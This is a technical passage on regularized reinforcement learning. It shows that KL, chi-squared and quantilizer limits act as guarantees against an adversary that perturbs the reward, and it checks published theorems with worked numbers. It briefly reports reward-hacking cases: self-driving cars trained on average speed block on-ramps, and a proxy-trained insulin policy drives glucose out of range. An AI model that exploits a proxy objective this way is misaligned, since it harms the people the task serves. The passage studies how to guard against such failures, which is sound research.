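For every reward in the feasible set, the policy earns at least its regularized value, which is its expected original reward minus the KL penalty. This holds for any policy, including a bad one, but the softmax policy has the highest guaranteed minimum because it has the highest regularized value, (1/β) log Z. The guarantee only bounds the level of reward, so some other policy might still earn far more under the changed reward.

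The limit depends on β and π0 but not on the rewards or the agent's policy. The original reward is always feasible, since Δr = 0 gives an average of exactly 1. Cutting the reward of one action requires raising the reward of another, unless π0 never takes the action being cut. No cut can reach (1/β) log(1/π0(a)), because that action's exponential term alone would then use up the whole limit. With β = 1, this ceiling is 0.69 for an action that π0 takes half the time and 6.9 for one that it takes once in a thousand. The adversary can therefore cut rewards most for actions that π0 rarely takes, which fits the concern that a reward function is least reliable for actions outside ordinary behavior.

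A smaller β enlarges the set. As β approaches zero, the constraint applies only to the average, E_π0[Δr] ≤ 0, so the adversary may make huge cuts as long as it offsets them on average. The adversary loses the ability to cut any reward as β goes to infinity. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* proves the same two extremes for a related penalty on the distribution of states an agent visits.

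### Working the two-action example

A has a mean payoff of 2 and B of 1.5, π0 is 50/50, and β = 1. The softmax weights are 0.5 × exp(2) = 3.695 and 0.5 × exp(1.5) = 2.241, so the soft optimizer chooses A with probability 0.622. The adversary subtracts log(0.622/0.5) = 0.219 from A's payoff and log(0.378/0.5) = −0.281 from B's. A's payoff becomes 2 − 0.219 = 1.781, and B's becomes 1.5 + 0.281 = 1.781.

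The two actions pay the same because the agent chose the softmax policy. Other policies provoke other replies:

| Probability of A | Δr on A | Δr on B | A then pays | B then pays | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2.000 | 1.500 | 1.750 |
| 62.2% | 0.219 | −0.281 | 1.781 | 1.781 | 1.781 |
| 80% | 0.470 | −0.916 | 1.530 | 2.416 | 1.707 |
| 99% | 0.683 | −3.912 | 1.317 | 5.412 | 1.358 |

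At 50%, A still pays more after the adversary's reply, so the agent does better by moving toward A. At 80%, B pays more and the agent does better by moving back. Only at 62.2% does it have no reason to move. The general result takes one line. Put the softmax formula into the best reply, and

Δr(a) = (1/β) log(exp(βr(a))/Z) = r(a) − (1/β) log Z

so r(a) − Δr(a) equals (1/β) log Z for every action. In the example, this is the logarithm of the average of exp(2) and exp(1.5), or log 5.935 = 1.781.

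Ortega and Lee established the game and this indifference result in 2014. They point out that indifference is a familiar property of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Indifference also means that the order of moves doesn't matter. If the adversary had to move first, the agent would take whichever action had the highest payoff, so the adversary's best move would be to give every action the same payoff c. The lowest c that the limit allows satisfies E_π0[exp(β(r − c))] = 1, and solving for c gives (1/β) log Z again.

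The agent gets this value by randomizing. An agent that always took A would face a cut of almost 0.693 and could count on only 1.307, since the adversary could use nearly all of its limit on A by assigning an enormous reward to B, which the agent would never collect. An agent that spreads its probability can't lose so much, because the adversary must set the cuts before it knows which action the agent will draw. Ortega and Lee therefore describe random policies as protection against adversarial costs. This reason to randomize is separate from the need to explore, and it applies even to an agent that has nothing left to learn.

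As the penalty strengthens and β shrinks, the cut to A in the adversary's best reply to the softmax policy rises toward 0.25, A's lead over the average reward under π0, but never exceeds it. At β = 10, the agent takes A 99.3% of the time, and the cut is 0.069. At β = 0.1, the adversary may cut A by up to 6.9, but its best reply cuts A by only 0.247. With a strong penalty, the agent stays so close to 50/50 that the adversary has little to gain from a large cut to A and a matching raise to B.

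Suppose A is really worth 1.5, as in the first section, which is 0.5 less than the agent thought. This is feasible only if B is worth at least 2.546, which is 1.046 more than the agent thought. If B is worth exactly 2.546, the agent's 62/38 policy earns 1.895, above its floor of 1.781, although always choosing B would have earned 2.546. If B is still worth 1.5, E_π0[exp(Δr)] is 1.324, so this reward lies outside the set. The policy then earns only 1.5, which doesn't contradict the guarantee but shows how easily a plausible error can fall outside it.

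### Many steps and a fixed transition kernel

Ortega and Lee divide the penalty on the policy by β but not the adversary's payment, so their costs are lower than the Δr above by (1/β) log β for every action. The difference is zero at β = 1 and never affects the policy or the indifference result. More seriously, they treat only a single decision. They defend this by noting that an agent facing many decisions can be modeled as choosing one complete plan at the start, but acknowledge that the simplification hides the problem's dynamics.

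Those dynamics matter for deciding whether the adversary represents ambiguity about the reward or about the world model. In the one-step example, either a lower payoff in the good state or a lower probability of that state could explain the cut to A, but only a change in reward can raise B to 1.781. To show in general that the adversary changes the reward, we need a setting that represents the reward and the world model separately.

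*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) derives this adversary for Markov decision processes, where a transition kernel P gives the probability of each next state after each action. The agent chooses state-action frequencies μ(s, a), the discounted share of time that it spends in state s taking action a, instead of choosing a policy directly. These frequencies have to be consistent with P, the starting state and the discount factor γ. For example, an agent can't spend half its time in a room that it can reach only by a rare accident. Let K_P be the set of all μ that some policy can produce.

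For a given reward r′, the best achievable return is

RL_P(r′) = max over μ in K_P of Σ μ(s, a) r′(s, a)

The theorem of Husain and colleagues covers any objective R(μ) that is concave in the frequencies, apart from a mild continuity condition:

max over μ in K_P of R(μ) = min over r′ of { RL_P(r′) + (−R)*(−r′) }

The agent on the left maximizes its regularized objective, while an adversary on the right picks a new reward function r′ to minimize the best achievable return. The conjugate term is the adversary's penalty. If R is the expected reward minus a convex penalty on the policy, this term depends on r − r′, so the adversary is penalized for departing from the original reward. With a KL penalty on the policy, this is the many-step version of the game above, where Δr = r − r′.

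The kernel P appears on both sides, and it is the same P. Each step of the proof preserves it:

1. Replace −R by the conjugate of its conjugate, which introduces r′ as the adversary's variable.
2. Exchange the order of the maximum over μ and the minimum over r′. A minimax theorem permits this because K_P is compact and the expression is linear in μ.
3. Recognize the remaining maximum over μ as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with reward r′ and the original dynamics.

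The minimum ranges over all bounded functions of states and actions, while the transition kernel stays fixed. The agent may therefore be wrong about the reward for an action in a given state, but its beliefs about where each action leads remain correct. This is the formal evidence that a penalty on the policy represents reward ambiguity.

Husain and colleagues also derive the form of the worst-case reward. Under a condition that the usual penalties meet, possibly after a harmless rewriting, it is

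r′(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

for some function V that assigns a value to each state. Under this reward, the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the next state comes to V(s) whatever the agent does, which is indifference again. The adversary has to know P to construct such a reward. Far from distorting the dynamics, it relies on them to work out how much each action is worth.

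Another theorem in the same work shows that the regularized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward r′ even when the regularizer is removed. This is a weak guarantee for a KL penalty, because if every action has the same reward under r′, every policy is optimal for r′. In the two-action example, an agent trained on a reward of 1.781 for both actions could learn to always take B, so the worst-case reward alone doesn't lead an agent to the soft policy.

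The result's generality also limits what it can prove. Husain and colleagues apply it to imitation learning, where an agent has no reward function and only tries to match an expert's frequencies. The duality also produces an adversary here, which keeps rewards low in general but is penalized heavily for low rewards along the expert's path. Since imitation learning involves no reward to be unsure about, the existence of an adversary is no reason to adopt the objective.

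In small experiments, they trained agents on deliberately altered rewards, using the bonus for random actions (an entropy bonus) that Eysenbach and Levine studied, and then tested the agents on the true rewards. In a pendulum task they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or below, which made bad positions look acceptable. In a simulated running task they added about 3 to every reward of zero or less. In both tasks some entropy was better than none, but too much made the results worse. The alterations were fixed in advance and did not come from the penalty's feasible set. The runs therefore show that randomness helped with two particular wrong rewards, but they do not test the theorem, which does not depend on experiments.

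### Could the same penalty hide a different adversary?

A derivation that holds the kernel P fixed doesn't rule out another in which P varies and the reward stays fixed. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* proves that a penalty that depends on the policy and the kernel but not on the reward cannot exactly equal the loss from a worst case over kernels for every reward function, unless the penalty is always zero.

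The proof needs only a constant reward. If every action in every state gives the same reward, the agent's return doesn't depend on which states it visits, so an adversary who changes the kernel can't reduce it. A penalty that represented this adversary would have to be zero in that problem, and because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward, it would have to be zero in every other problem too. In the two-action example, suppose A and B both give a reward of 1.5 in both states. No error about the states can reduce the agent's return, yet an 80/20 policy still incurs a KL penalty of 0.193. An adversary who changes the reward can produce this penalty by cutting A's reward by 0.470 and raising B's by 0.916, which lowers the agent's average reward by 0.193.

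The theorem rules out the claim that the soft optimizer's objective equals a worst case over world models, but it allows weaker claims. A penalty that can't equal the worst case over kernels may still give a lower bound on it, and *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* and the work of Eysenbach and Levine both include such a bound.

The same paper also has a result about bad luck rather than wrong beliefs. For an entropy bonus of any strength, one can construct a problem in which the bonus lowers the average return in the worst few percent of outcomes by any chosen amount. The example suggests that this happens because the soft optimizer uses only A's mean reward of 2. It would choose A with the same 62.2% probability if the reward were always 2 instead of 4 or 0. A penalty on the policy has no term for the spread of an action's rewards, so it can't steer the agent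 toward safer actions.

### The adversary in each state

Husain and colleagues describe the worst-case reward through a value function, while Ortega and Lee describe it through the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the two descriptions agree for the optimal policy. They also work out the feasible set, which is missing from both earlier papers, and extend the analysis to α-divergences, a family that includes KL.

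In a problem with many steps, the limit E_π0[exp(βΔr)] ≤ 1 applies separately in each state, so the adversary can't pay for a cut in one state with a raise in another. The guarantee keeps its form, with discounted sums in place of single rewards and the same kernel on both sides. The best reply to the optimal policy becomes

Δr(s, a) = (1/β) log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) is the regularized value of state s. Their difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the action's *advantage*, a standard reinforcement learning measure of how much better the action is than the agent's overall prospects in that state. The adversary subtracts this advantage from the reward, which leaves every action worth V(s).

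The adversary changes only the immediate reward, even though the advantage also includes future value. Suppose two actions both give zero immediate reward but lead to states with discounted values of 2 and 1.5. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the adversary subtracts 0.219 from the first action's reward and adds 0.281 to the second's, the same numbers as before. These changes to the immediate rewards offset the difference in future value, while the transitions still follow P.

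Brekelmans and colleagues note that this equation can be rearranged into a condition that reinforcement learning researchers already call *path consistency*. The condition is that the immediate reward plus the discounted next value, minus (1/β) log(π/π0), is the same for every action in a state. Researchers have trained agents since 2017 by minimizing violations of it. An agent that satisfies the condition everywhere has found both the best regularized policy and the equilibrium of the game, without representing any opponent.

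Brekelmans and colleagues calculated the adversary's reward changes, Δr, for every move in a grid world. The agent receives +5 for picking up a pill, −1 for stepping into water and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. They trained it by tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each square, with a uniform reference policy and three penalty strengths. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right, toward the goal, and raises the reward for moving up or down, toward the water. With the strongest penalty, these changes are large, the policy stays quite random and its regularized value is low. With the weakest penalty, the policy is almost deterministic and the adversary can make only small changes.

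This demonstration illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. Brekelmans and colleagues calculated each perturbation by putting the trained policy into the formula (1/β) log(π/π0), so the pattern of cuts and raises followed directly from the policy. They also confirmed that all the moves in each square had equal value after the perturbation, which shows that training had converged to the regularized optimum, because the values would not all be equal under other policies. This check doesn't show whether a designer's actual mistakes about pills and water would resemble the adversary's changes, and nobody moved the pill or changed the penalty for water to see how the agents would perform.

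### Adding a margin

The limit of 1 looks like a natural constant, but it is only one choice among many. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with an adjustable budget ε. For a single decision, it allows every perturbation with

(1/β) log E_π0[exp(βΔr)] ≤ ε

Setting ε = 0 recovers the earlier limit. A positive ε lets the adversary subtract a further ε from every action's reward, which lowers the worst case to E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π0) − ε. In the two-action example, ε = 0.1 allows for both rewards being 0.1 too high, and the worst case falls from 1.781 to 1.681.

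The earlier case in which A and B are both worth 1.5 needs a budget of 0.281. The floor is then 1.5, which is what the policy earns, because that mistake is the worst-case reward with another 0.281 taken from each action. Raising the budget ε lowers every policy's floor equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The same soft optimizer is therefore the right answer to adversaries with budgets from zero to very large, and the budget its designer had in mind can't be inferred from its behavior. Someone who wants to quote a guarantee has to choose ε separately and accept the lower floor that comes with it.

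Liu and colleagues focus mainly on a redundancy in these sets, which is that many different rewards rank all policies the same way. For example, a designer can give the agent a bonus for entering a state and take it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. This is *potential-based reward shaping*, and it changes the reward at many steps without changing the ranking of policies. An adversary that searches the feasible set by trial and error can waste effort moving among such rewards. Liu and colleagues replace each group of equivalent rewards with a single representative and prove that this leaves the worst-case value of every policy unchanged.

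In eight simulated tasks, including locomotion, Atari games and pen manipulation, the replacement raised the average return of KL-penalized agents by 39%. It also reduced the losses from perturbed rewards in the locomotion and reaching tasks. Every policy keeps the same worst-case value, and the KL objective ranks policies as before, so these gains must come from easier training and not from protection against a new set of errors.

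## Deriving the adversary for quantilizers and other limits on the policy

A KL penalty grows as a policy moves away from the reference policy π0, whereas a quantilizer sets a hard limit on how far it can move. The quantilizer ranks actions by reward, keeps the top actions that together have probability q under π0, and samples from them in proportion to π0. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). If π0 describes how likely a person is to take each action, a quantilizer is a compromise between imitating that person and maximizing reward.

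Suppose π0 gives equal probability to four actions with rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer chooses between the first two at random and averages 3.5. The reference policy averages 2.5 and a maximizer gets 4. The quantilizer takes each of its two actions twice as often as π0 does, and in general it satisfies

π(a) ≤ π0(a)/q for every action a

No policy within this cap has a higher expected reward than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer gives the highest-reward action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

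### The cap as a game

To find the adversary, treat the cap as a penalty that is zero when the policy obeys it and infinite otherwise. The conjugate is then the largest value of Σ π(a)Δr(a) that the cap allows, again without requiring the π(a) to sum to one. That means π(a) = π0(a)/q wherever Δr(a) is positive and zero elsewhere, so the conjugate is (1/q) E_π0[max(Δr, 0)]. The KL adversary saves on its penalty by raising some rewards, but this one gets nothing for a raise and therefore only makes cuts. Write the cuts as a cost c(a) ≥ 0, and the game is

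max over π, min over c ≥ 0 of { E_π[r − c] + (1/q) E_π0[c] }

Each unit of cost on action a subtracts π(a) from the agent's total and adds back π0(a)/q. If π(a) exceeds the cap of π0(a)/q, each unit lowers the total, so the adversary can drive it down without limit. If the agent obeys the cap for every action, the adversary can't lower the total at all.

In equilibrium, the costs must also give the agent no reason to change its policy. Costs of the form c(a) = max(r(a) − t, 0) achieve this, where t is a threshold at the edge of the top fraction. In the example, t can be anything from 2 to 3. At t = 3, the adversary puts a cost of 1 on the best action and none on the others, which leaves rewards of 3, 3, 2 and 1. The agent can get 3, and the adversary's payment adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, for a total of 3.5. At t = 2, the top two actions have costs of 2 and 1. The agent can then get 2 and the payment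 is 1.5, so the total is again 3.5.

The guarantee is easier to use if we limit the adversary instead of penalizing it. Suppose the costs it assigns may average at most k under π0. A policy that obeys the cap then has an expected cost of at most k/q, because it never multiplies the probability of any action by more than 1/q. With k = 1 in the example, the adversary can put a cost of 4 on the best action, which the quantilizer takes half the time, for an expected cost of 2, the maximum. MIRI gives the same bound for smaller fractions, noting that a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of π0, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

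A given budget also picks out the best q. A policy guarantees its expected reward minus k times its largest probability ratio:

| Policy | Mean reward | Largest ratio | Guarantee at k = 0.5 | Guarantee at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.75 | 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Reference policy | 2.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

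The choice q = 0.5 is right for any budget between 0.25 and 0.75. With a budget of 1, the agent should sample from the top three actions, and above 1.5 it should copy π0.

The derivation leaves the world model unchanged. The agent uses p0 to work out r(a), and the adversary then subtracts a cost without changing the probability of any event. Some of the adversary's costs also can't be reinterpreted as errors about the world. In the two-action example, the adversary may put a cost on B, although no mistake about the states could make B worse. The cap therefore represents one-sided reward ambiguity, in which the reward function may overrate actions but never underrates them. A cost of 0.5 on A covers the case in which A is really worth 1.5, the same as B. This cost averages 0.25 under π0, and no compensating raise is needed here.

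### Quantilizing over many steps

Limits on how much an agent can raise the probability of each action compound over a sequence. If an agent may double the probability of each action, it can make a state that lies three unusual actions away eight times as likely, and a particular sequence of ten unusual actions 1,024 times as likely. MIRI notes that Taylor's paper found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One could instead limit how much the agent can raise the probability of each complete plan, but if a long plan can become at most twice as likely, there is little room to improve individual steps.

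Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal policies avoid this dilemma by assuming that the unknown cost adds up over time. The adversary attaches a cost to each state, the transition probabilities stay fixed, and the average cost over the states that the reference policy visits may not exceed k. Let μ(s) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s, and μ0(s) the same share under the reference policy. The worst-case value of a policy is then

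E_μ[r] − k × max over s of μ(s)/μ0(s)

As before, the adversary does the most damage by putting the whole budget on the state whose share has grown the most. But the agent usually can't just sample from the top fraction of states, because its visits have to be consistent with the transitions. With geometric discounting, the agent needs no memory of earlier states, though it may have to randomize, unlike an agent following an ordinary optimal policy. Kosoy (2018) proves in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time, so the protection doesn't make planning fundamentally harder when the agent knows the transitions.

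### The same cap on beliefs

A similar cap can apply to the world model. Suppose the adversary chooses a model m of the states to minimize the average payoff, with m(s) ≤ p0(s)/q for every state s. It assigns the worst state as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next worst, and stops when the probabilities sum to one. The result is the average payoff over the worst fraction q of outcomes, called *conditional value at risk* in finance. For four equally likely states with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and q = 0.5, it is 1.5.

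So the same cap on the same four numbers gives 3.5 when the agent controls the distribution and 1.5 when the adversary does. The formulas are mirror images too:

mean of the top fraction = min over t of { t + (1/q) E[max(x − t, 0)] }

mean of the bottom fraction = max over t of { t − (1/q) E[max(t − x, 0)] }

Despite this resemblance, a quantilizer can act differently from an agent that is cautious in the financial sense, as the two-action example shows. With q = 0.5 and a 50/50 reference policy, the quantilizer always takes A, because A has the higher mean and makes up half of π0. An agent that maximizes conditional value at risk with q = 0.5 always takes B, because the worst half of A's outcomes yields nothing. At q = 0.8, the quantilizer takes A 62.5% of the time. At the same q, the belief-side adversary can lower the good state's probability to 37.5%, which gives A and B the same expected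 value of 1.5. Raising q makes both agents less extreme by moving the quantilizer toward π0 and the risk-averse agent toward trusting p0.

### Chi-squared penalties

Between the KL penalty and the hard cap lies the chi-squared divergence, here applied to policies:

χ²(π‖π0) = E_π0[(π/π0 − 1)²]

Brekelmans and colleagues cover it as one member of their α family, since at α = 2 their divergence is half of χ². With a penalty of χ²/(2β), the best policy is

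π(a) = π0(a) × max(0, 1 + β(r(a) − t))

with t set so that the probabilities sum to one. Probability now rises linearly with reward, not exponentially, and it reaches zero for actions that are bad enough. For the four actions:

| Reward | Reference policy | KL, β = 1 | Chi-squared, β = 1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 64.4% | 58.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
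| 2 | 25% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.2% | 0 | 0 |

The adversary's reply comes from the derivative of the penalty, as it did for KL. It is (1/β)(π(a)/π0(a) − 1), minus a constant that reduces the adversary's payment to zero. An adversary who pays nothing does exactly the same damage if it may choose any perturbation with

E_π0[Δr] + (β/2) Var_π0[Δr] ≤ 0

The adversary can vary the errors across actions only if it also makes the average error favorable to the agent. In the two-action example with β = 1, the soft optimizer takes A 62.5% of the time, and the adversary cuts A by 0.219 and raises B by 0.281, which matches the KL adversary to three decimals. The two limits are nearly the same for small perturbations because the series expansion of the logarithm in the KL limit also begins with the mean and half the variance.

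The KL optimizer, the chi-squared optimizer and the quantilizer differ widely when π0 rarely takes a high-reward action. Suppose π0 takes one action once in a thousand times, and that action has a reward of 10 while all others have zero. At β = 1, the KL optimizer takes it 95.7% of the time and the chi-squared optimizer takes it 1.1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it 10% of the time. The KL adversary can cut the action's reward by at most 6.9, which isn't enough to make it unattractive, whereas the chi-squared adversary can cut it by up to 499.5.

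A further variant takes the square root and uses λ√χ² as the penalty. The reward errors then have to satisfy two separate conditions. They may not average above zero under π0, and their standard deviation under π0 may not exceed λ. The rules side by side:

| Limit on the policy | Reward errors the adversary may use | Most the policy can lose | Largest cut to a one-in-a-thousand action |
|---|---|---|---|
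| KL/β | E_π0[exp(βΔr)] ≤ 1 | KL/β | 6.9 (β = 1) |
| λ√χ² | mean at most 0, standard deviation at most λ | λ√χ² | 31.6 (λ = 1) |
| χ²/(2β) | mean plus β/2 times variance at most 0 | χ²/(2β) | 499.5 (β = 1) |
| π/π0 ≤ 1/q | costs only, with mean at most k | k/q | 1,000 (k = 1) |

The parameters have different units, so how fast each ceiling grows as an action becomes rarer matters more than the figures in the last column. The KL ceiling grows with the logarithm of 1/π0(a), the square-root version with the square root of 1/π0(a), and the other two in proportion to 1/π0(a). The KL penalty in the first row is the usual choice, but one of the lower rows matches the view of a designer who thinks the reward function might be wildly wrong about unusual actions.

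### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The limits above are conditions on a reward error that nobody can observe. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a property that a designer might be able to estimate. They assume that the available reward function, which they call a proxy, has a correlation of ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. When the researchers trained self-driving cars on average speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

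Their theorem turns the correlation into a chi-squared penalty. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and G its gain in true reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

G ≥ (1/ρ)[g − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

To prove this, we standardize both rewards and subtract ρ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the reference policy, the difference has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π0 to π can raise its average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². This is the adversary in the second row of the table, where the correlation determines λ.

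Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve for the worst case directly. Their adversary may choose any true reward that has the required correlation and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The guarantee becomes

G ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − g²)

The g² appears because the adversary can't change the part of the true reward that the proxy predicts, so it can do damage only through the part of the policy's shift that the proxy doesn't explain.

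If the rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are the proxy and ρ = 0.9, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 has χ² = 1 and g = 0.894. The first formula guarantees a true gain of 0.51 standard deviations, and the second guarantees 0.61. If the true reward has the same mean and standard deviation as the proxy, the worst-case true rewards are about 4.07, 2.30, 2.70 and 0.93. The adversary has swapped the order of the second and third actions and, to keep the correlation at 0.9, slightly raised the reward of the first. The quantilizer's expected true reward is then 3.18, still well above the reference policy's 2.5.

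The sharper formula doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements, because both bounds are positive exactly when g² exceeds (1 − ρ²)χ², which here means a correlation above 0.447. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but their bound isn't above zero for any policy. In such a problem, an agent that requires a guarantee of improvement has to stay with the reference policy.

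### Penalizing actions or visits

In these theorems, χ² compares the shares of time that the two policies spend in each state taking each action, rather than their choices within a state. Brekelmans and colleagues derive the conjugates for both kinds of penalty. When the penalty applies to shares of time, the adversary still changes only rewards, but a single limit covers all states and actions together, so it can offset a reward cut in one state with a raise in another.

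Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a lower bound on the true gain when there are many steps. For example, in a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin, and a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy does. Each action looks much like the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

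They trained policies in this simulator with each kind of penalty, using the coefficient that worked best. In thousands, the median true rewards were:

| Penalty | On actions | On states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|
| KL | −73.4 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared | −74.8 | −47.6 |

The reference policy scored −72.6, and training on the proxy without a penalty gave −599. Here the score depended heavily on what the penalty measured and very little on which divergence it used. In a small grid world with a tomato-watering robot, the divergence also mattered, with chi-squared on visits scoring 9.17 and KL on visits scoring 6.86. For a language model that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The comparison slightly overstates how well every method would do in practice, because choosing the best coefficient requires the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

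Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their objective in the same kinds of environments and got better worst-case returns than the earlier method. This is weak evidence by itself, because they trained their agents on that measure. In a more informative test on traffic and pandemic control, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Their policies had higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations. They also tried a smaller feasible set, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features. This restriction helped against errors in the weights, but the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features the designer had left out.

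None of these limits constrains the adversary in regions that the reference policy never reaches, so in theory the agent avoids those regions. In practice, the programs estimate the ratio of visits with a second neural network. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the earlier method trained this network too little, which let its agents enter such regions. Longer training reduced the problem. They detected no visits to such regions in the pandemic and diabetes simulators, but they caution that the network may have missed them.

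## Checking which reward errors are covered

The same penalty on the policy can correspond to different sets of reward errors. For the KL penalty, different authors use different sets, and each can prove that the worst case in their set equals the penalty. A reader therefore needs to check which reward errors are in the set behind a claim of robustness.

In the two-action example, the 62/38 policy loses 0.030 to the KL penalty. A set of reward errors matches this penalty for this policy if the largest average cut in the set, 0.622Δr(A) + 0.378Δr(B), is 0.030. One such set contains only the error that makes the reward 1.781 for both actions. Another contains every error whose average cut is at most 0.030, including one that lowers A's reward by 100 and raises B's by about 165.

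The choice narrows if one set has to work for every policy. An error Δr can then belong to the set only if E_π[Δr] − (1/β) KL(π‖π0) is at most zero for every π. The policy that maximizes this expression is the soft optimizer for a reward of Δr, and the maximum is (1/β) log E_π0[exp(βΔr)]. The condition is therefore E_π0[exp(βΔr)] ≤ 1, which defines the feasible set of Brekelmans and colleagues. This is the largest fixed set that yields the KL penalty, but not the only one. The subset of errors for which E_π0[exp(βΔr)] = 1 produces the same worst cases.

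### Does the set contain the original reward?

Many reinforcement learning programs have no explicit reference policy and instead add an entropy bonus, −(1/β) Σ π(a) log π(a). With n actions and a uniform π0, KL(π‖π0) equals log n minus the entropy of π. Adding the entropy bonus therefore differs from subtracting the penalty (1/β) KL(π‖π0) only by the constant (log n)/β, so in a one-step problem both objectives have the same best policy. This also holds in longer tasks if every state offers the same number of actions and the agent can't change how long the task lasts.

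The constant does change the adversary. Under the entropy bonus, the adversary's best reply is

Δr(a) = (1/β) log π(a)

This is never positive, since no probability exceeds 1, so the adversary only raises rewards. In the two-action example, it adds 0.474 to A's reward and 0.974 to B's, which brings both to about 2.474. The policy is then guaranteed to get at least 2.474 under every reward in the set. But it gets only 1.811 under the original reward, where no action gives more than 2, so the set can't contain the original reward.

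The limit on the adversary shows the same thing. For entropy it is

Σ exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1

and an error of zero makes the left side n. Eysenbach and Levine used this form of the limit, and Brekelmans and colleagues trace two odd conclusions to it. One is that agents with an entropy bonus are not robust for the reward they train on. Eysenbach and Levine write this while explaining their theorem about changed dynamics, but their plots of reward errors suggest it as well. For a choice between two actions that pay 2 and 1, the original reward lies outside the plotted set.

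The other conclusion, which the paper describes as somewhat surprising, is that a larger entropy bonus makes a policy robust to fewer rewards. This follows from the limit, because with a larger bonus (a smaller β) the adversary must raise rewards further before they enter the set. If the adversary makes two equal raises, each must be at least 0.069 at β = 10, 0.693 at β = 1 and 6.93 at β = 0.1.

Brekelmans and colleagues correct both conclusions by restoring the constant. One can lower every reward in the entropy set by (log n)/β, or replace the 1 in the limit with n. Either change gives the KL set, which contains the original reward and grows as the penalty strengthens. The table shows whether three possible true rewards belong to each set:

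| True rewards of A and B | Entropy, β = 0.1 | Entropy, β = 1 | Entropy, β = 10 | KL, β = 0.1 | KL, β = 1 | KL, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1.5 (original) | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.9 and 1.7 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The agent's policy at a given β is the same under entropy and KL, so the two halves of the table differ only because of the constant.

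Eysenbach and Levine nearly made the correction themselves. In the same appendix, they required the set to include a given reward and asked which other rewards it could then include. Under this requirement, a larger bonus allowed more rewards, and Brekelmans and colleagues point out that this second plot matches the KL set.

Eysenbach and Levine's theorem on reward errors has a similar mistake. They bound the logarithm of Σ exp(Δr(a)) by an adjustable ε and state that the worst case equals the entropy objective for some positive ε. In a single decision, raising ε by any amount lowers the worst case by the same amount, so equality requires ε = 0. Setting ε = log 2 in the two-action example gives the KL set and its floor of 1.781.

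The quickest way to test a published guarantee is to compare it with the highest reward any action receives. If the guaranteed minimum is above that reward, it can't apply to the original reward function. The KL value always passes this test because it lies between the average reward under π0 and the highest reward.

### Does the set change with the policy?

Brekelmans and colleagues derive a set of reward errors from a penalty. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), which extends 2021 work by Derman, Geist and Mannor, goes in the other direction. Its penalty is the most reward that an adversary limited to a given set of errors can take from a policy. If the adversary may choose any errors whose squares sum to at most 1, the penalty is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. In the two-action example, the best policy under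 this penalty takes A 68.9% of the time and has a worst case of 1.089. A designer who has evidence about the size of the errors can use it to choose the set, which then determines the penalty.

For the KL penalty, however, Derman and colleagues look for a set that reproduces a penalty already in use. At β = 1 they arrive at a separate limit for each action:

Δr(a) ≤ log(π(a)/π0(a))

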